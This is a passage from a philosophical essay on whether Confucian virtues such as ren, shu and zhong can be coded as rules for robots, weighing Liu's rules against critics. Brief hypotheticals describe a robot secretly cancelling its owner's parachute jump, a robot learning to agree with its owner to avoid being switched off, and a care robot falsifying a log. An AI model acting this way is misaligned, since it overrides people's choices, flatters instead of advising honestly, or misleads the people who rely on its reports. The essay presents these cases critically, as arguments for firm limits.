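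Reciprocity (*shu*) is almost absent from these designs and experiments. The 2022 system doesn't take into account how people would feel about an action. If a supervisor tells a robot to announce a colleague's poor results in front of the whole office, the robot will do so unless a norm forbids it. Liu's non-imposition rule would at least require the robot to consider how much the colleague would hate this. The closest thing to *shu* in the experiments is the warning in the dice game that cheating would leave less for the next person, but that warning wasn't part of the Confucian advice.

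Humaneness (*ren*) appears mainly as a goal. Williams and colleagues want each role to specify which actions are benevolent, but they let designers decide this with a utilitarian calculation or a set of ordinary norms. The more distinctively Confucian part of *ren* is helping people to improve, and there is little evidence yet that robots built on roles do this. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reported that people thought a robot fulfilled its role better when it gave role-based refusals, but found no evidence of greater self-reflection. The students who gave away more tickets acted kindly on one afternoon, but the study didn't follow them after that.

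Kim and Strudler's proposal and the 2025 paper rely on roles and their norms rather than on the three virtues. This may be enough for a kitchen robot. But a hospital robot could tell a man sitting beside his dying wife that visiting hours are over without violating any norm of its role. Its designers would have to add an exception for cases like his, and they would need something like humaneness to think of it.

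## Can Confucian virtues be written as rules at all?

A hospital can add an exception for a man at his dying wife's bedside once somebody has thought of it. Several critics doubt that any number of such exceptions would amount to a virtue. Liu's work is open to this criticism because she admits in her 2023 chapter that Confucian ethics is not "rule-governed" and then converts it into seven rules. In her 2022 paper, as Di Toro reports, she also prefers virtue ethics to utilitarianism because it centres on the agent rather than on actions, but her own rules are mostly about what a robot does.

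Any of these objections would defeat Liu's rules if it showed that a robot would behave worse with the rules than without them, however well they were worded. If better wording or an extra rule would solve the problem, the objection counts only against the current draft. Some of the objections refute only what Liu claims about a robot that follows her rules.

### Wu Tongli and the textbook code

In 2020, Wu Tongli published the most thorough critique, a response to the three rules of 2017, in the Chinese journal *Wen Shi Zhe* (*Literature, History and Philosophy*). According to Hou (侯), Wu first objects to the thought experiments, because trolley cases and their driverless-car versions leave out things that matter. A car might reasonably put a pregnant pedestrian or a child ahead of its passengers, but a principle of protecting passengers first takes no account of who is on the road.

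Liu could answer that the role rule ignores such facts on purpose, to stop the car from comparing people. A more detailed rule isn't always better, either. In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on automated driving ruled out any choice between victims based on age, sex or physical condition, and a car that looked for pregnant women would be making that kind of choice.

Liu also says that designers don't build artificial moral agents "merely to deal with the trolley problem". She uses the two trolley cases as a test, and a simplified test can be good at finding faults. A crash laboratory leaves out rain and traffic, but a car that crumples badly there will probably crumple badly on the road. Passing the test proves much less. The two cases did expose a gap in Asimov's First Law, but they can't establish Liu's conclusion that the Confucian model is "superior to the other three ethical models",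 so Wu's criticism weakens that comparison more than it weakens the rules.

Wu then accuses Liu of "ideal rule-ism", which 侯 summarizes as the belief that designers can write a universal and rational system of rules for every moral situation, and that a robot which applies it strictly will stay out of moral danger. Wu understands why it seems natural to regulate an AI with something like a textbook, since an AI has no emotions to distract it and no interests of its own to defend.

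Liu rejects the first belief in the 2023 chapter. She agrees with Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, two early researchers in machine ethics, that nobody can write a specific rule for every situation. She adds, in discussing righteousness, that no universal principle applies in every situation either, so her robot also has a databank and a way of learning. But Wu may have been right about the version he read. Liu cites a 2019 paper in her passage on learning from virtuous agents, so she must have written at least part of the chapter after 2017.

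She is less clear about the second belief. Her conclusion quotes, without disputing it, the Andersons' view that machine ethics should ultimately produce a machine guided by an ideal principle or set of principles. Wu has the stronger argument. As the example of the man at the bedside at closing time shows, strict obedience to a rule is safe only in the situations its author had in mind.

### Learning, or rules that people can revise

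If nobody can foresee every case, one answer is to rely less on rules and more on learning. Wang Liang argues for this in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能* (*How Can AI Make Moral Decisions That Suit the Situation?*), written soon after ChatGPT appeared. He thinks Kantian and utilitarian algorithms fail because real situations are too complex for a theory that engineers impose top-down. People acquire virtue by imitating exemplary people and building up practical wisdom from moral experience. Wang finds that both processes fit some existing machine learning methods very well. For example, a hospital robot might learn by observing experienced nurses that they let some visitors stay after closing time.

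*An Analysis of Meta-value Norms in Artificial Intelligence Value Alignment* (2026), a Chinese paper, makes the opposite case, that bottom-up methods can't replace norms set from above. It proposes one very abstract norm, that the way people and machines live together should be capable of becoming universal. More specific goals and ways of behaving under that norm are all incomplete and open to revision, but anyone who revises one must give the fullest reasons they can.

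This is a good reply to Wu because it keeps the rules without claiming that they are complete. A ward could start with a fixed end to visiting hours. A nurse who wanted an exception for the families of dying patients would write down the reason, so next year's staff would understand it. A robot that had only imitated the nurses might behave just as well on most evenings, but if it began sending out the wrong people, there would be no written rule to correct.

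Liu's hybrid design already combines the two approaches. She could add the requirement to give reasons without changing any of her seven rules.

### What each virtue loses

Wu's most interesting objection, as 侯 reports it, is that loyalty (*zhong*), reciprocity (*shu*) and humaneness (*ren*) all concern the changing relationship between a person and a community, and all require people to act as the context demands. Liu reduces loyalty to keeping to a role, reciprocity to a list of forbidden acts, and humaneness to asking permission before doing good and refusing to abet evil.

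Suppose a robot helps a man to dress after a stroke. In the first week, it is kind to do up his shirt buttons for him. By the sixth week, it is kinder to let him struggle with them, but on the morning of his brother's funeral it may be kind to do them up again. The three rules of 2017 would not produce this pattern. Helping him dress is the robot's role each time, none of the choices comes near the worst thing that could happen to him, and learning to manage buttons isn't moral improvement. The flexibility rule of 2023 requires the robot to choose whatever is most appropriate, but doesn't specify how to determine what that is on a given morning.

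Confucius behaves much as Wu would expect. In *Analects* 11.22, Zilu asks whether he should act at once on what he learns, and Confucius tells him to consult his father and elder brothers first. When Ran Qiu asks the same question, Confucius tells him to act at once. A third disciple asks about the contradiction, and Confucius explains that he urged Ran Qiu on because Ran Qiu hangs back, and restrained Zilu because Zilu has energy enough for two. No single rule about when to act would have suited both students.

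Wu is therefore right that the rules don't contain the virtues. But they let a robot do the right thing with the buttons, and they would still stop it from robbing the man. His objection shows that a robot needs something besides rules, but it would be a reason to drop the rules only if the robot did better without any.

Confucius also explained *ren* through a list of forbidden acts. In *Analects* 12.1, which Liu quotes, he tells Yan Hui not to look, listen, speak or act when doing so is against ritual propriety. Yan Hui was his best student and presumably needed rules less than anybody. Wu could reply that the list is short only because all the difficulty is in knowing what "propriety" means, which a student spent years learning from people who practised it. Liu's terms "appropriate" and "trustworthy" have the same problem, and her robot has only a databank to learn them from.

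Xunzi, who lived in the third century BCE, provides a stronger Confucian precedent for written rules. Unlike Mencius, he thought that human nature was bad, that people had created morality, and that only a strict education could therefore make them moral. Di Toro describes a proposal by the philosopher Li Chenyang to apply this view to AI, in which a Xunzian approach would mainly mean devising effective rules.

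Xunzi suits robots rather well because they lack the innate sentiments Mencius described, so Liu has more reason to follow Xunzi than she acknowledges. The fit isn't perfect, because Xunzi expected training to transform the student, whereas a code may only restrain the machine. Li himself wants to draw on Mencius too, and says that AI in social and care settings should also have a "heart".

### Is it still *ren*?

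A more radical version of Wu's complaint appears in 3:16 AM's *why i think a confucian and aristotelian turn is impossible*, which uses the philosopher Kit Fine's work on essence, or what makes a thing the thing it is. Early Confucian *ren* depended on hierarchical ritual relationships, and the essay treats this dependence as part of its essence. On this view, anyone who removes the hierarchy and keeps a general benevolence has replaced *ren* with another virtue of the same name, rather than modernised it. No rewording of the assistance rule could meet this objection, because a home robot has no place in the ritual order of ancient China.

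Confucius himself changed the meaning of *junzi* by using it for people of good character, whatever their rank. Later Confucians also broadened *ren*. Wang Yangming, as 侯 mentions, extended the sympathy people feel for their relatives to birds, plants and even stones. A tradition that has changed its central terms this much can probably survive another change, although at some point the new meaning has too little connection to the old one to matter. Liu's assistance rule, which keeps moral improvement and drops most of the rest, may be close to that point.

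Even if the essay is right, the robot would still refuse to help write a fraudulent letter, though Liu would have to stop calling the rule an account of *ren*. The objection is serious for a scholar of the *Analects*, but it makes almost no difference to the person who would have received the letter.

### When a robot adjusts its own rules

Wu thinks ideal rule-ism assumes that people, unlike AI, are moral agents who can bear responsibility. He argues instead that an AI has genuine autonomy and should count as a moral agent if it can judge a situation independently and adjust its rules as it uses them. Hou (侯) explains that by autonomy Wu means only that the machine's rules are complex enough for it to make predictions and act on its own, not that it has the autonomy people have.

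Wu's position is closer to Liu's here than his critique suggests. Liu also thinks robots can be moral agents, "albeit artificial", and a robot that followed her 2023 flexibility rule well would pass his test. They differ over what such a machine may do. Wu treats the ability to adjust rules as a mark of agency, while Liu wants the robot's role to bind it before anything else.

Other philosophers writing in Chinese are more sceptical. Duan Weiwen, in 侯's survey, calls present AI a "pseudo-subject" because it imitates the functions of a mind without having a will or self-awareness. Ho Tsung-hsing (2020), in *反思機器人的道德擬人主義* (*Reconsidering Moral Anthropomorphism about Robots*), holds that robots and people should not be bound by the same moral rules, even if a robot counts as a moral agent whenever it behaves as well as a person. He relies on P. F. Strawson's point that people in relationships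 hold attitudes such as resentment and gratitude towards one another. Ho argues that robots aren't persons and can't take part in such relationships, so they should face stricter limits than people on paternalism, which means overriding someone's choices for their own good.

A woman who secretly cancels her brother's parachute jump has probably gone too far, but he can shout at her, she can tell him how frightened she was, and they may soon make up. If his robot cancels the jump, he has nobody to forgive, even if the robot produces an apology.

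If Ho is right, robots need some explicit rules that people can do without, which is a problem for the view that rules are the wrong form for robot ethics. His argument is also a reason for caution about Wu's test. If a robot adjusted a rule and hurt someone, the company responsible for it could try to avoid blame by saying that the robot was a moral agent and had made its own decision. Duan wants to distinguish responsibility for designing an artificial agent from responsibility for controlling it. Both can stay with people even when the machine has some freedom to interpret its rules.

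### The *junzi* is not a vessel

*Analects* 2.12, which says that the *junzi* is not a vessel or tool, was already a problem for the role rule, and Seok considers whether it rules out the whole enterprise. He asks if "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron and reports that many Confucian scholars think it is. On his reading, a vessel is a limited tool that delivers the appearance of virtue. Confucian virtue isn't a programmed rule of conduct, so the ideal person can't be an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. He also cites Roger Ames's view that a person is an open-ended range of experiences expressed through particular roles and relationships. If an algorithm isn't a person and processing information isn't a relationship, a computer can't cultivate these virtues.

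The saying supports two complaints that need different answers. The first is that a vessel is narrow. This applies to a robot that only dispenses pills, but not to a language model that can draft a will, comfort a widow and translate Xunzi. Designers can fix narrowness by widening the role, although Liu has safety reasons for keeping it narrow. The second complaint is that a vessel delivers only the appearance of virtue, which could be equally true of the language model.

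Seok proposes building AI around relationships. He observes that systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini treat users generically and anonymously, applying a universal standard of conduct without necessarily recognising any particular relationship. A Confucian system would recognise its social surroundings, tell its relationships apart, and play definite roles, such as a user's friend, adviser or companion. Moral dispositions suited to each relationship could then emerge from the interaction. Seok thinks designers could train a system to recognise the duties of its roles, though he doesn't expect perfect virtue, which is hard enough for people. The Colorado group's robots already do some of this, but with norms that people wrote in advance.

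A robot that learned its character only from its owner could turn out badly. If the owner thanks it for agreeing and switches it off for objecting, it will learn to agree. A young Confucian also had parents, teachers and ritual to correct him, and friends who could leave him. Seok writes that his approach "complements or replaces" the rule-based one, but it would be much safer as a complement, with the robot keeping a duty to refuse wrongdoing whatever its owner prefers.

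Ho doubts whether a robot can be in a relationship at all. The philosopher Sor-Hoon Tan, whom Seok cites, worries that AI replaces interactions between people, which Confucians think are essential to a good life. If she is right, better robot companions could make things worse. Rules about how they speak to people would not prevent this, but building porters and cleaners instead of companions might.

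Di Toro reads the saying as a claim about wholeness, meaning that nothing the *junzi* does is separate from morality. People approach this ideal through long effort of both body and mind, taking in values through study and making good conduct their own through ritual. She leaves open whether AI could develop in the same way, but she has doubts. In Chinese thought, the heart-mind (*xin*) is the seat of emotion as well as reason, and she wonders whether virtues without a body are even imaginable. She also cites Gan Chunsong, who thinks the joys and frustrations of learning are an essential part of it.

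Tian Haiping (2025) argues in *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents* that AI lacks subjecthood and so can't ultimately become more than the implement it started as. Peng Guoxiang takes the opposite view, according to 侯's survey. He draws on the old doctrine that all things form one body to argue that people shouldn't regard AI merely as a tool for human use, and that an AI with consciousness and feelings might become a friend.

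We can decide whether a care robot should falsify a log without settling this dispute. A machine can follow a good rule without being a *junzi*, as most people do. Confucius also didn't treat "vessel" as an insult. In *Analects* 5.4, his gifted disciple Zigong asks Confucius what he thinks of him, and Confucius calls him a vessel. When Zigong asks what kind, Confucius names a precious one that held grain offerings in the ancestral temple. Being such a vessel falls short of the ideal, but it would be a respectable role for a robot.

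Liu can't quite stop there, because her hope for "superior" robots belongs to an ethics she describes as "moral elitist". The vessel objection defeats the idea that seven rules could produce such a robot, but she could give up that hope without weakening the rules.

### Overconfident companies

The remaining objections are more about who would use a Confucian code, and for what, than about what virtue is. Bay (2021), in *Four challenges to Confucian virtue ethics in technology*, argues that writers on the subject have neglected four problems: whether this kind of ethics applies to technology at all, how it deals with collective issues, the "epistemic overconfidence" of technology companies (thinking they know more than they do), and the danger that Confucian virtue ethics would amplify that overconfidence. Bay accepts that it may have benefits, but thinks stronger hierarchies, wider inequities,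 more data collection and harm to democracy could outweigh them. He doesn't directly oppose Confucian virtue ethics, but wants answers before anyone bases guidelines or regulations on it.

The challenges about applicability and collective issues both bear directly on robots. Wu's and Seok's arguments are versions of the first, and the second applies because all of Liu's rules are about how a single robot should behave. Four hundred delivery robots in a small city might each wait politely at the edge of the pavement for a customer. None would be disloyal to its role or do anything people would greatly mind, but together they would make the pavement impassable for a woman in a wheelchair. Making each robot more virtuous would not fix this, but the city could limit how many may wait in one street. This additional rule would need to bind the companies as well as their machines.

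Bay's worry about personal data applies to robots too, and more so the better they follow Confucian advice. A robot that applies the non-imposition rule well needs to know what each member of the household hates most. One built on Seok's plan also needs to know who is friends with whom and who has stopped speaking to whom. An insurer or a blackmailer would pay well for those records. None of Liu's seven rules limits what a robot may collect or pass on, although the rule about trustworthiness could reasonably include keeping secrets. A designer could add an explicit limit, but the robot would then sometimes give offence because it had no record of an old quarrel.

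Overconfidence is mainly a fault of companies, and a robot's rules can't correct it, but the robots could make it worse. A firm that advertised its robots as morally superior might come to believe it, and treat customers' complaints as signs of the customers' own moral failings. The firm would also choose the virtuous people for the databank, and might well pick several of its own staff.

One possible reply comes from Lan, Zhu and Liu (2021), in *The Rule of Virtue*. (Zhu is Qin Zhu of the Colorado group, and Liu is Yongmou Liu.) They invite Western critics, who often call technocracy, or government by technical experts, antidemocratic and dehumanising, to reconsider it in light of Confucian ethics. Confucians ask a great deal of people in power, so a company that took the tradition seriously would have to examine its own conduct before its customers' conduct. But asking leaders to be virtuous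 is weak protection against overconfidence, since overconfident people are the least likely to notice their own faults.

In *Analects* 2.17, Confucius tells Zilu that knowledge means recognising what you know and what you don't. A manufacturer that followed this advice would let outsiders test its robots before selling them, and would publish the cases in which they failed.
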